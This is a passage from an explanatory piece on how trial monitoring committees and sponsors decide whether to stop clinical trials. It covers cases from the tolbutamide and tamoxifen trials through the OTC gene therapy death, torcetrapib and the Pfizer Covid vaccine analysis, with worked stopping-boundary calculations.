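The 2002 decision reveals little about who held the authority, because the boundary had been crossed and the board and the sponsor both favored stopping. In 2004 no boundary had been crossed and the board gave no clear recommendation, but the sponsor still had the power to stop the trial. NIH officials had to weigh the results themselves, which sponsors normally avoid. That was easier to defend because the NIH was not selling estrogen. The FDA notes that government sponsors can face different conflicts of interest from companies. A manufacturer that overrode a divided board would have found it harder to show that it had acted for the participants' sake.

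### A suspension the board had not requested

Later in 2004, the leaders of another trial stopped treatment without a recommendation from their own board. The Alzheimer's Disease Anti-inflammatory Prevention Trial (ADAPT) was testing whether two painkillers, naproxen and celecoxib, could prevent dementia in people aged 70 or over with a family history of the disease. On December 17, the National Cancer Institute halted treatment in a different celecoxib trial because the drug appeared to increase heart attacks and strokes. ADAPT's steering committee suspended both drugs the same day.

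ADAPT's own results did not show the same clear danger from celecoxib. They did show a weak sign of heart trouble on naproxen, a drug the other trial's warning had not covered. The monitoring board had reviewed the data shortly before and had not called for the trial to stop. But the trial's leaders had practical reasons to stop it, since participants who had just heard the news about celecoxib might well have refused to keep taking it.

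News from another trial is a legitimate reason to stop, but deciding who should assess it is difficult. The FDA points out that the best decision often depends on the unblinded data, which may show whether the same harm is appearing and whether the benefits outweigh it. Normally only the monitoring committee has those data. A steering committee that acts first may protect participants sooner, but it gives up the chance to find out whether they needed protection. In ADAPT, the suspension left too little evidence to draw a firm conclusion about naproxen.

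### When a board disagrees in public

Committees usually deliver their objections in private, but in March 2021 the board overseeing AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial wrote to government health officials as well as to the company. AstraZeneca had announced on March 22 that the vaccine was 79 percent effective against symptomatic Covid-19, based on 141 cases. The board objected that this figure relied on old data and that newer data were less favorable.

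Shortly after midnight, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the NIH institute that had organized the board, made the concern public, saying AstraZeneca might have used "outdated information". On March 25 the company published an updated figure of 76 percent, based on 190 cases.

The dispute was about what AstraZeneca told the public rather than whether to stop the trial, and the correction was small. But it shows what an advisory board can do when it thinks a sponsor is misusing a trial's results. Although the board could not make the company change its announcement, it could alert a government institute that had helped support the trial and was willing to speak up. If a company had paid for the whole trial, the members might have had nobody comparable to turn to, and their confidentiality agreements could have discouraged them from going to the press.

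### When the funder withdraws

A funder can also end a trial for reasons unrelated to its results. In 2025 the NIH terminated thousands of research grants, many of them because their topics no longer matched the administration's priorities. A study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that November found that 383 clinical trials had lost funding between the end of February and mid-August, about one in 30 of the trials the NIH was supporting. More than 74,000 people had enrolled in the affected trials.

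When a funder terminates a trial's grant, no stopping boundary applies and the monitoring committee has no say, though its members can advise on how to withdraw treatment safely. Participants have accepted the risks and inconvenience of a trial that may now be unable to answer its question, as they do when a company ends a trial for business reasons. Some trials that lost grants may have stayed open. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered the NIH to restore hundreds of grants, but in August the Supreme Court allowed the agency to go ahead with terminations while the case continued.

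## What do monitoring committees do when the signal is ambiguous?

Most committees treat a stopping boundary as a guideline. When the results cross it, the members consider everything else they know about the trial before deciding whether to stop. Wittes, who sat on the board of a heart trial called CURE, says, "These are boundaries. We use them as guidelines." DeMets and colleagues see the committee's charter as a guideline too.

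Monitoring committees have the most room for judgment when few events have occurred, when endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures) conflict or assessors disagree, when a harm is unexpected, or when results from another trial have just come out.

### Too few events

CURE tested clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, in 12,562 patients with unstable angina or a certain type of heart attack. All patients were due to take aspirin, and half also received clopidogrel. The main outcome combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The board could consider stopping if the z-score passed 4 in the first half of the trial, or 3 in the second half, at two successive reviews at least three months apart.

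According to Wittes, z was 2.4 at the first look and 3.3 at the second, which came after about two thirds of the expected events. But seven patients on clopidogrel had bled into the brain, against one on placebo. A real difference of that size could offset part of the benefit, but eight events were too few to tell whether it was real. The board met again three months later and found that the benefit had persisted. With only three months of the trial left, it let the trial finish and did not tell the principal investigator that z had crossed the stopping boundary. The final count of brain bleeds was seven on clopidogrel and five on placebo, and clopidogrel had reduced the main outcome by 20 percent.

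The CURE board had a specific question that a few more months of data could help answer. Meanwhile, half the patients went without a drug that the members had good reason to think worked. The account of CURE in DeMets and colleagues' book acknowledges that some people consider this unethical. The board of HOPE, a trial of the heart drug ramipril, had a similar rule but made a different decision. It also waited for a second analysis after the results crossed the stopping threshold, found the benefit consistent across outcomes and groups of patients, and brought in the principal investigator. The ramipril comparison then ended early.

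A small number of events can also produce a large apparent benefit by chance. AML12, a British leukemia trial, compared five courses of chemotherapy with four. At an early count, there had been 7 deaths with five courses and 15 with four (Bastian, 2015, *The mess that trials stopped early can leave behind*). At two reviews in 1998, the hazard ratios were 0.47 (p = 0.003) and 0.55 (p = 0.002), so the extra course appeared to roughly halve the death rate.

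The committee had no stopping rule, but many trials would have stopped on figures like these. The members continued the trial because they did not believe that a fifth course could do so much after four. In the end, 157 patients given five courses had died, compared with 140 given four, and the hazard ratio was 1.09. In *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (2003), Wheatley, the trial's statistician, and Clayton, the committee's chair, looked for differences between the early and late patients that might explain the change in results and found none. They conclude that the early benefit was most likely chance, and that committees should not use fixed rules based on a p-value.

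A short calculation shows how much prior doubt can matter. Suppose that before the trial an expert was 95 percent sure that the true hazard ratio lay between 0.80 and 1.25, with 1 the most likely value. The second result in 1998 was 0.55, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.80. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the expert's belief is 0.114 and that of the result is 0.190. Weighting each by one over its squared standard error gives the trial's result about a quarter of the total weight:

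0.26 × ln(0.55) + 0.74 × ln(1) ≈ −0.16

This corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.85, with a range of 0.71 to 1.03. The expert would now expect a modest benefit but could not rule out that there was none. An expert who had started with a more open mind would have been much more impressed, so the answer depends on what the expert believed before seeing the trial's data.

### A benefit that may not last

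CHARM was a program of three trials that compared candesartan, a heart failure drug, with a placebo in 7,599 patients. Its committee's stopping rule was based on deaths from any cause across all three trials and, after the first 18 months, required a p-value below 0.001. At the fourth review, in March 2001, 260 patients on candesartan and 339 on placebo had died. The death rate was 24 percent lower on candesartan, with a p-value of 0.0006, so the results had crossed the threshold.

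The committee voted unanimously to continue, for five reasons:

- In two of the three trials, the difference in deaths was not significant even at the ordinary 5 percent level.
- Many reported heart failure admissions and cardiovascular deaths, the main outcome of each trial, were still awaiting expert review.
- Patients had been in the trials for a fairly short time, and one aim was to measure the effect over two years or more.
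- No earlier trial had shown that the drug prolonged life in heart failure, and a small pilot study had hinted at the opposite.
- Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it.

At the next review, the p-value was 0.00103, just short of the stopping boundary. By the end of the trial, 886 patients on candesartan and 945 on placebo had died, a 9 percent reduction (p = 0.055).

Kleist, in *Applied Clinical Trials*, describes the 24 percent as a "random high". The committee later suggested that candesartan may instead have prevented deaths early on and had little further effect. In the patients' first year there were 199 cardiovascular deaths on candesartan and 285 on placebo, and after that there were 492 and 484. The committee found this pattern only by searching the data afterwards, so it may not be real.

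On either explanation, stopping in 2001 would have led doctors to overestimate the long-term benefit. The patients on placebo also seem to have lost little by the delay, since the gap between the arms fell from 79 deaths in March 2001 to 59 at the end. The members could not have known that when they voted.

### Conflicting endpoints

In the Breast Cancer Prevention Trial, 13,388 women at high risk of breast cancer took either tamoxifen or a placebo. Doctors already knew that tamoxifen could cause cancer of the womb lining and dangerous blood clots. The committee had an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for breast cancer, and it reviewed the results four times:

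| Review | Breast cancers on placebo | Breast cancers on tamoxifen | Past the boundary? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1995 | 70 | 36 | No | Continue |
| April 1996 | 89 | 45 | Yes | Continue |
| March 1997 | 124 | 65 | Yes | Continue |
| March 1998 | 154 | 85 | Yes | Stop |

The 1995 result unambiguously fell short of the rule's stopping boundary, even though the placebo group had almost twice as many cancers. By the approximation used earlier for trials with equal arms, z was about 3.3, and the boundary at that point was about 3.65.

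To prepare for results that crossed a stopping boundary, the tamoxifen trial's monitoring committee voted on twelve sets of hypothetical results before the 1996 review. In two of these sets, tamoxifen had crossed the boundary for breast cancer, but six of the nine members who voted would still have continued the trial. None of the twelve votes was unanimous. Many members wanted to know more about long-term harms. They also expected that if the trial stopped, the women on placebo would start taking tamoxifen, making it impossible to compare the two groups.

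The committee therefore added a second measure, a global index of benefit and harm:

global index = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₁d₁₁

Each d is the difference between the arms in the proportion of women who had one of eleven outcomes, such as breast cancer, stroke or hip fracture, and each w is that outcome's weight. One version of the index weighted all the outcomes equally, and another weighted each by the share of patients who die of it within ten years. The committee would consider stopping for benefit only if the breast cancer result had crossed its boundary and the index also favored tamoxifen, for example with a standardized value above 1.96.

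In 1997 the index was about 1.4. In 1998 it was still short of statistical significance, but the committee voted unanimously to stop. By then, more than half the women had been in the trial for at least four years, and the reduction in breast cancer appeared in every age group.

The extra two years gave a better picture of tamoxifen's harms, including about 2.6 times the risk of womb cancer. But waiting also harmed the women on placebo. Over the same period, doctors diagnosed another 65 breast cancers in the placebo group, compared with 40 in the tamoxifen group.

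In the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), a harm crossed its boundary while the main result was still undecided. The trial gave hormones or a placebo to 2,763 women past menopause who already had heart disease. Most doctors expected the hormones to protect the heart, but two thirds of the way through, more women on hormones than on placebo had died of heart disease (p = 0.02). The board asked the sponsor to test a sample of the pills, in case someone had switched the two treatments. It then voted to continue, partly because the main outcome, which also included nonfatal heart attacks, was far from its boundary.

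Blood clots in the veins did cross their boundary. The excess was about four cases a year for every 1,000 women, and the board estimated that about one in ten would be fatal. The board considered this serious but not enough to end the trial. On its advice, the investigators told the participants and took extra steps to stop the treatment in any woman whose risk of clots had risen because of a fracture, cancer, major surgery or immobility. They also published the finding a year before the main results. In the final count, 34 women on hormones and 12 on placebo had clots.

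Warning participants and changing the protocol was a reasonable compromise while the trial might still have found a heart benefit. In the final year, the board learned that the chance of finding one was close to zero. No other outcome was trending in the hormones' favor either. The board continued the trial anyway because it thought belief in hormones was so widespread that only a definitive result would change medical practice.

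This is harder to defend. DeMets and colleagues point out that the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, puts participants' well-being before the interests of society. The women knew about the clots and could leave, but they did not know that the trial had almost no chance of showing a benefit. It ended with 172 heart attacks or coronary deaths on hormones and 176 on placebo. The result led to new treatment guidelines, but hormone sales did not fall appreciably until 2003, after the larger Women's Health Initiative trial had also reported.

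### Conflicting assessors

Sometimes assessors disagree about what happened to the patients. *Good news and bad news* (Gallo, 2020) describes a cancer trial whose main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until a patient's disease worsened or the patient died. The patients' own doctors and a central panel of radiologists each judged from scans whether a tumor had grown. The protocol made the panel's judgment the official one.

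At the interim analysis, after about 60 percent of the planned events, the local doctors' assessments gave a hazard ratio of 0.69, which crossed the boundary for benefit. The central assessments of the same patients gave 0.90, which reached the threshold for futility.

The trial team had suspected beforehand that the central figures might be biased. When a local doctor decides that a tumor has grown, the patient usually stops having scans. If the central panel disagrees, it has no later scans to check for growth, so the patient drops out of its analysis at that point. Losing these patients can distort the comparison because they are not typical, since their own doctors thought they were getting worse.

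The monitoring committee told the head of the steering committee and a few of the sponsor's managers, who had no part in running the trial, that the results had crossed both boundaries. The sponsor then set up a new panel, which reviewed the disputed cases without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Its assessments gave a hazard ratio of 0.74, which did not quite cross the boundary for benefit. The trial continued, and the sponsor amended the protocol to make the new panel's judgment the official one.

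The new measure may well have been the most accurate of the three. But Gallo points out that the change favored the drug, and that the people who made it knew how badly the drug was doing on the original measure. Blinding the new panel could not change the fact that they had redefined the measure after the results were known. Developers of AI models face a similar choice when two tests of the same capability disagree.

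### An unexpected harm

The University Group Diabetes Program (UGDP) began enrolling American patients with type 2 diabetes in 1961 to test whether common treatments prevented complications. One was tolbutamide, a pill that lowers blood sugar. Nobody expected it to affect death rates in a trial of this size, and the protocol mentioned deaths only briefly.

The steering committee of the University Group Diabetes Program monitored the trial's results itself, without an independent committee. It had two members from each of the twelve clinics and two from the coordinating center. By 1968 they were worried about deaths among patients taking tolbutamide. In June 1969 they voted 13 to 12 to stop using the drug, then argued over who had been entitled to vote. Meinert, who was deputy director of the coordinating center, recalls in *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program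 2* (2019) that the rules did not cover proxies or stand-ins because everyone had expected to decide by consensus.

Deaths from heart and circulatory disease were about two and a half times as common on tolbutamide as on placebo (p = 0.005), but the difference in deaths from all causes was not significant. The press reported the news in May 1970, but the full results did not appear until November, so doctors had to answer frightened patients without having seen the data. Meinert believes many doctors had rejected the study before they could read it.

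Some critics held that the investigators had no basis for acting on deaths, since the protocol had not named them as an outcome. Others, according to Tattersall's history of the trial, pointed out that the tolbutamide group had started with more heart problems. James Moss argued in 1975 that the controversy rested on ten deaths, because 30 patients had died on tolbutamide and 20 in each of the other groups. Tattersall reports that the excess of cardiovascular deaths would no longer have been significant if doctors had attributed three deaths in each group to different causes.

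The first objection is weak, because a committee that ignored deaths just because the protocol didn't mention them would be failing its patients. The others are more serious. Randomization makes it possible to account for chance differences between groups, but a particular trial can still have them. Moss's arithmetic shows that a small change in how deaths were classified would have changed the result, though it doesn't show that anyone misclassified a death. A decade after the first results, Kilo, Miller and Williamson (1980), in *The Achilles heel of the University Group Diabetes Program*, argued that the death rate on placebo had been misleadingly low.

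Cornfield (1971) defended stopping tolbutamide as a "prudent decision", since the drug had shown no benefit and might be dangerous. He also challenged the critics, arguing that if the evidence against the drug was as weak as they thought, it would be ethical to repeat the trial.

Cornfield's defense is persuasive for the participants. They had little to gain from staying on tolbutamide, so even uncertain evidence of harm was enough reason to stop. But stopping also ended the chance to learn whether the drug raised deaths overall, which left the question open for other patients. The FDA's proposed warning took thirteen years to reach the label. Later research on sulfonylureas, the drug family that includes tolbutamide, has not settled the matter. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* cites one review of 115 trials that found 22 percent higher odds of death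 and another of 72 trials that found no significant difference. Two large trials found no added cardiovascular risk, according to *Review of the cardiovascular safety of dipeptidyl peptidase-4 inhibitors*.

The dispute also strengthened the case for independent committees. Thomas Chalmers, a senior official at the NIH, thought investigators had a conflict of interest in deciding whether their own trial should continue. Meinert regrets the separation that followed, because the investigators know the weaknesses of their data better than any outsider.

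### News from other trials

In the 1990s, two trials tested interferon beta-1b, a multiple sclerosis drug, in patients with an advanced form of the disease. The European trial stopped two years early, and its investigators announced that the drug slowed the progression of disability. The North American trial was at an early stage and had hundreds of patients on placebo. If the European result was right, those patients were missing an effective treatment.

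The North American committee looked at its own data and decided to continue. The trial stopped early for futility in November 1999 because the drug was not delaying disability. Bastian reports that it took another large trial to settle the question, and that a 2011 systematic review called the evidence that the drug does not work for these patients "conclusive". If the committee had accepted the European result, doctors would have had one favorable trial and no good evidence against it.

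### The objection to discretion

A committee that is free to weigh everything can find a reason for almost any decision. Arguments from plausibility show the danger, because anyone who dislikes a result can call it implausible. In AML12, the committee members distrusted a benefit because it seemed too large, and they were right. The HERS board gave less weight to an excess of deaths partly because earlier research had favored hormones, but that research turned out to be misleading. The UGDP's critics used similar reasoning to dismiss a harm.

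Waiting for a difference to fade can also go wrong. Kleist describes ASCOT, a trial of blood pressure drugs, whose committee suggested in October 2003 that the investigators might stop because more patients were dying on atenolol than on amlodipine. The investigators continued, thinking the gap might close. In December 2004 the death rate was still 24 percent higher on atenolol, and they stopped at once.

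The published cases may also make committees look wiser than they are. Many of the best accounts, including those of CURE, CHARM and HERS, come from people who helped run or monitor the trials. Such people have more reason to write about avoiding a false alarm than about waiting too long.

But following the rule can also lead to a bad decision. Besides the aducanumab trials, Wittes gives the example of pimavanserin, a drug for psychosis in people with dementia. The committee recommended stopping for benefit once the results crossed the boundary. The trial included several kinds of dementia, and in June 2022 advisers to the FDA voted 9 to 3 against recommending the drug for patients with Alzheimer's disease. Wittes thinks the committee should not have followed its boundary.

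A fixed rule cannot deal with a result like seven brain bleeds against one, so committees need some discretion. That discretion is easiest to defend when a committee briefly delays announcing a benefit to answer a specific question. It is much harder to defend when the signal is a harm, or when the trial continues only to persuade other doctors.

### What written reasons add

Written reasons let other people judge a decision, even though they don't prevent a bad one. CURE's published report disclosed that the results had crossed the boundary and that the board had continued the trial to learn more about major bleeding. Readers could then check whether the extra months had clarified the bleeding risk. CHARM's charter was less helpful because it called for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" that would be likely to influence medical practice, a standard that almost any result could fall short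 of.

A committee's reasons are more convincing if it records them before seeing the results. The tamoxifen committee's votes on hypothetical cases showed in advance that crossing the stopping threshold would probably not be enough to end the trial, so nobody could say the members had made up their concern about long-term harms afterwards. Gallo thinks his trial's organizers should also have documented early why they trusted the new assessments most.

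Without an agreed charter, even a unanimous monitoring committee may struggle to get its recommendation followed. RESOLVD, the pilot study that had made the CHARM committee hesitate, had no formal charter and no stopping boundaries. When its monitoring committee voted unanimously to stop for safety, the leaders of the steering committee disagreed, and the two sides turned out to have different ideas of the monitoring committee's role. An expert panel found no clear evidence of harm but advised against lightly overturning a unanimous vote.

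A committee that continues past a stopping boundary also needs to record what would make it stop later. In a trial of two drugs to prevent fungal infections in people with AIDS, one drug crossed the boundary for preventing infections while the survival figures favored the other. The board continued, which was sensible given that doctors had confirmed only 22 serious infections. But the plan set no further threshold, and at later reviews the members struggled to say which result, if any, should end the trial.

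## How have money and ambition affected decisions to stop trials?

Members of a monitoring committee normally gain nothing if a treatment succeeds, but the people who invented it, own it or have promised it to investors may gain a great deal. These people often have the power to stop the trial, and their interests can lead them to continue it after a stopping rule has been met. They can also lead them to end a trial to save money when no stopping rule has been met.

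### The OTC gene therapy trial

Ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) is a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. Boys born without it fall into a coma within days and die if untreated. In April 1997 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania began testing a disabled cold virus that carried a working copy of the OTC gene into the liver. James Wilson, who directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, was the trial's sponsor and had also signed the FDA's form as the trial's investigator.

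The trial tested safety in adults with little or no illness from the deficiency. Wilson (2009) explains in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* that the team decided against treating newborns because parents with a dying child could not consent freely. The team planned six groups of three volunteers. Each group's dose was half a logarithm higher than the one before, or about 3.2 times as much virus, so the last group received about 300 times as much as the first.

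The protocol graded side effects by severity and set rules for stopping. If two patients had Grade II reactions, which counted as mild, the study would go on hold until the team, the ethics boards of two hospitals and the FDA accepted an explanation. A single reaction of Grade III or worse would halt the study. The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) began the last stage of proceedings to bar Wilson from receiving experimental drugs. In it, the agency charged that he had let the study continue after two patients had Grade III rises in liver enzymes, a sign of liver injury.

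According to an earlier FDA letter, *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), the team discussed some of the Grade III reactions with the agency, which each time let the team enroll one more patient. All four patients in the fourth dose group had Grade III reactions. At a December 1999 public meeting covered by The Daily Pennsylvanian, the university's student newspaper, an FDA official said that the researchers had called the agency after the first two, reported the next two in written data two months later, and gone on to the next dose without consulting the agency.

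The team had obtained the FDA's spoken permission for every earlier dose increase. Its consent form told volunteers that the team would discuss each group's results with the agency before raising the dose.

The researchers therefore made the first exceptions to the stopping rule openly and with the regulator's agreement. They may have learned from this to report a Grade III reaction rather than stop the trial. When they then raised the dose on their own, they may have seen it as a smaller step than it was.

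The team also rewrote the stopping rule. One patient had a Grade III reaction on June 25, 1998, and the first revision of the section containing the rule is dated July 1998. A second followed in November. The timing suggests that the team was responding to what it had seen, either to loosen the rule or to clarify it. A bad reaction can be a good reason to reconsider a rule, but Wilson did not submit either revision to the FDA, so the agency could not review them and held him to the wording it had approved.

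The hospitals' ethics boards had to rely on the team's reports, and the FDA found these badly inaccurate:

- In August 1998, seven weeks after the June reaction, Wilson wrote to the university's board that there had been "no significant treatment-related or procedure-related toxicities". He added that just over half the participants had enzyme levels raised to less than 1.5 times the upper limit of normal. One patient's level had reached 7.9 times that limit.
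- A table sent to the boards covered only the first 48 hours after treatment, which left out reactions that appeared later.
- In August 1999 Wilson wrote that "all participants have remained well". According to the FDA, six patients had suffered Grade III reactions since the previous year's report.

Five weeks after that last letter, on September 13, 1999, the team treated Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson with a mild form of the disease. He was the second patient in the sixth group, although the researchers had agreed with the FDA that a man could be treated only as the third patient in a group, since men with the deficiency may be more fragile. The protocol's limit for blood ammonia was 70 micromoles per liter, and his level was 114 three days before treatment and 91 the day before. He had a massive inflammatory reaction, his organs failed, and he died 98 hours after receiving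 the virus.

From November 1999 to January 2000, after Gelsinger's death, the FDA inspected the institute's records. But it had already received some of the crucial information. University officials said at the December meeting that the agency had received the delayed report on the fourth group months before Gelsinger's treatment. FDA staff could have ordered a clinical hold when they read it. Gelsinger's father, Paul, blamed the agency for failing to oversee the experiment properly.

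Nobody can say whether obeying the rule would have saved Gelsinger. A halt after the fourth group would have guaranteed that people outside the team reviewed the severe reactions in all four of its patients before anyone received a higher dose. But the FDA had let the study continue after earlier reactions and might have done so again. Gelsinger's immune reaction also differed from the liver problems in earlier patients, and the woman who received the same dose just before him recovered from a fever and flu-like symptoms.

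### Wilson's defense and his stake

In Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), Wilson said the team went ahead after the liver reactions because they were "the kind of toxicity we would have expected" from animal studies, and seemed manageable. That is a reasonable medical judgment, but the team could have made it when they wrote the rule. Researchers can exempt a reaction they expect and think they can manage in the protocol, where the regulator and the ethics boards can object.

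His own article offers several other explanations. The team and the FDA communicated 86 times before the trial went on hold. The protocol changed constantly, with as many as 54 changes in a single revision, which confused both the researchers and the agency. The ammonia limit did not specify when the level had to be below 70, and Gelsinger's level fluctuated around 70. The institute's quality staff, never more than seven people, covered up to seven research programs at once.

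Wilson also defends the decision not to immediately report monkey deaths in other experiments. Those monkeys had received older versions of the virus at a much higher dose, and monkeys given the trial's version at the same high dose survived. The team's minutes recorded this reasoning and a plan to include the deaths in the next annual report. The FDA said it should have been told sooner, and Wilson now agrees. He accepts that several of the government's charges had merit and calls the lapses "inexcusable", but maintains that nobody on the team meant to mislead.

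His financial interest was in Genovo, a gene therapy company he had founded before moving to Pennsylvania. Genovo funded research in his laboratory but did not sponsor or directly fund the trial, and OTC deficiency was too rare to offer much of a market. The university, which also owned Genovo stock, limited him to a non-voting stake of less than 30 percent and barred him from a formal job at the company. It also had him give up royalties and set up two committees to oversee the relationship. The eleventh page of the consent form disclosed that he, the university and Genovo stood to gain from a successful outcome.

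Wilson at first thought the accusation of a conflict of interest was unfounded. He later concluded that it was legitimate, because any success in gene therapy would probably have attracted investors to the whole field, including Genovo. He adds that academic scientists have other motives, which the university's restrictions did not address. They compete for recognition, which brings them grants and promotion, and they come to believe in the technologies they develop. Wilson thinks these motives are very hard to separate from the hope of financial gain.

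The university had tried to allow for this by keeping Wilson away from the patients and putting Steven Raper, a surgeon, in charge of their care. But Wilson remained the sponsor, so he was still responsible for deciding what the team reported to the FDA.

In 2005 the researchers and their institutions settled with the government without admitting wrongdoing. The University of Pennsylvania and Children's National Medical Center, where one of Wilson's colleagues then worked, each paid a little over $500,000. Wilson could take part in trials under a designated monitor but could not lead one for five years. The university had separately settled a lawsuit by Gelsinger's family for an undisclosed sum.

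Because of the settlement, the FDA's charges never received a full hearing. The agency had also narrowed them. In 2000 it listed five patients, some with fevers, whose unexplained Grade III reactions should have stopped the study. In 2002 it listed only the two with raised liver enzymes.

### ILLUMINATE

Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol, and the company hoped it would prevent heart attacks. ILLUMINATE, the trial meant to prove it, randomized 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, the established cholesterol drug that Pfizer sold as Lipitor, and half took atorvastatin alone. Researchers planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years.

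Pfizer badly needed torcetrapib. Lipitor brought in $13 billion a year but would soon lose its patent protection, and the company had few other products close to market (Berenson, 2006, *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*). Berenson puts the investment in torcetrapib at nearly $1 billion, while *Pfizer Ends Clinical Trials for the CETP,Torcetrapib (Illuminate) Due to Safety Concerns* (Pharma Manufacturing) gives a reported $800 million. On November 30, 2006, the chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib would be "one of the most important compounds of our generation" (Honey, 2007, *Drug designed to raise HDL levels falls down*).

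The monitoring board reviewed deaths every month and other outcomes every quarter, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006). About a month before Kindler's speech, the board had formally told Pfizer that it saw no reason to stop. On the evening after the speech, Berenson reports, the board called to recommend ending the trial. Among patients taking torcetrapib, 82 had died, compared with 51 in the other arm.

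Pfizer's chief scientist heard the news at seven on Saturday morning. The company's senior leaders were on a conference call by eight, and it took them less than three hours to decide to end the trial. That afternoon Pfizer began telling the trial's hospitals and clinics to take patients off the drug, and it informed the FDA at four o'clock. By the end of the day it had abandoned torcetrapib altogether.

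The approximation used earlier for trials with equal arms shows how strong the evidence was. There were 133 deaths, so an even split would have put 66.5 in each arm:

z = (82 − 66.5) / √(133 / 4) = 15.5 / 5.77 ≈ 2.7

A single test would give a two-sided p of about 0.007. But the board looked at the data every month, and for twenty equally spaced looks, Pocock's method requires a z of about 2.67 at each. The result barely meets that standard and falls short of Haybittle and Peto's 3. Compared with harm boundaries in earlier trials, it exceeds the one for breast cancer in the Women's Health Initiative (2.32) but not the one that stopped two drugs in CAST (2.97).

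The number of deaths was therefore convincing but not overwhelming. The board also had evidence that heart failure and other cardiovascular problems were more common on torcetrapib. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) published the full results in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*. The risk of death was 58 percent higher on the drug (p = 0.006), and the risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25 percent higher (p = 0.001).

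A z value near the boundary can also change quickly, which helps explain how the board saw no reason to stop one month and recommended stopping the next. For example, if the earlier count had been 75 deaths to 50, z would have been 2.2.

Some people asked whether the board had waited too long. *Responsibilities weigh heavily on DSMBs* (PharmaTimes, 2007) reports an editorial by two cardiologists, Jensen and Hampton, who thought the board had been right to continue until it was reasonably confident that the drug was harmful. Nobody had a strong reason beforehand to expect the drug to kill people, and many patients stood to benefit if it worked. Jensen and Hampton also thought Pfizer had acted properly.

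Pfizer's response was quick and complete, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to commercial pressure than the size of the loss suggests. Ending the trial was right for the patients, and it was probably also the cheapest option left. The money was already spent, and by the time Pfizer learned of the deaths, its own monitors had concluded that the results could not turn in the drug's favor, and an independent board knew the numbers. Continuing would have meant spending more on a drug with little prospect of approval, while patients died and the risk of lawsuits grew. Merck was then facing lawsuits over Vioxx, a painkiller it had withdrawn after studies linked the drug to heart attacks.

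Pfizer had made itself vulnerable to bad news earlier, by paying for a large trial that counted deaths as well as measuring cholesterol and by giving the interim results to a board it did not control. The FDA praised the company for running such a trial before the drug was on sale, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). If torcetrapib had been approved without such a trial, few doctors would have noticed the extra deaths, because they would have prescribed it mainly to people already likely to have heart attacks.

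### Closing a trial to save money

A company can also have a financial reason to stop. The CONVINCE trial compared verapamil, a blood pressure drug, with two older and cheaper ones in more than 16,000 patients. The sponsor closed the trial at the end of 2000, two years early, for what it called business reasons, although the results had not crossed a stopping boundary. Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie, in a 2003 editorial in *JAMA*, called the decision "a broken pact with researchers and patients".

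The sponsor had not seen the results by arm, so it could not have timed the stop to make its drug look better. But stopping early made the trial less precise. CONVINCE was designed to show that verapamil was about as good as the older drugs, and it needed roughly 2,000 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths to do so. It ended with 729, including 364 on verapamil and 365 on the other drugs. The hazard ratio was 1.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.18.

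In a trial with equal arms, the standard error of the log hazard ratio is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. With 729 events it is 0.074, which gives the published interval. With 2,000 events it would have been 0.045, and the interval around the same hazard ratio would have been about 0.93 to 1.11. After patients had taken part for an average of three years, the investigators still could not rule out that verapamil raised patients' risk by 18 percent, and they had to report that they had not demonstrated equivalence.

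Companies sometimes stop trials for partly scientific reasons. Drexel, Lewis and colleagues, in *The age of randomized clinical trials*, describe two trials of bococizumab, another Pfizer cholesterol drug. Some patients developed antibodies that made it less effective. Pfizer decided not to sell the drug and stopped both trials, one of which turned out to favor it. The company had reason to doubt the drug, but patients had volunteered to find out whether it prevented heart attacks, and the trials only partly answered that question.

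Stopping boundaries limit only what a sponsor may conclude from the data, so they don't prevent it from ending a trial for business reasons. According to *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, sponsors could stop for any reason in 55 percent of a sample of trials, and could review the data during the trial in 19 percent. A sponsor with both powers could see disappointing results, stop the trial, and cite business reasons. Sponsors had both powers in at most 19 percent of the sample, and the figures don't show how often they used them.

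Disclosure is the main safeguard. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), part of the standard guideline for reporting trials, recommends that investigators report who decided to stop, what part the funder played and which outside factors affected the decision. This at least lets readers tell whether a trial stopped for business or scientific reasons, though participants learn the reason too late to reconsider enrolling.

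### Dropping an early look

In the autumn of 2020 Pfizer was under political pressure over its Covid-19 vaccine. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on November 3, and Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had said the trial might have an answer by the end of October. Many scientists feared a rushed approval, and more than 60 had written to Bourla asking the company not to apply before late November.

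Pfizer's protocol for its Covid-19 vaccine trial planned the first interim analysis after 32 cases of the disease. If the vaccine and placebo groups were the same size, the vaccine would pass with no more than 6 cases among vaccinated people, against 26 in the placebo group, which is an efficacy of 77 percent. At the second analysis, after 62 cases, it would pass with up to 15 cases among vaccinated people, an efficacy of 68 percent. If the vaccine passed, Pfizer could seek authorization while the trial continued.

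After talks with the FDA, Pfizer and its partner BioNTech dropped the 32-case analysis. William Gruber, a Pfizer vaccine executive, told the news site STAT that in late October the companies had stopped testing swabs and stored them during the talks. Testing resumed the day after the election. By then there were 94 cases, and on November 9 Pfizer announced that the vaccine was more than 90 percent effective.

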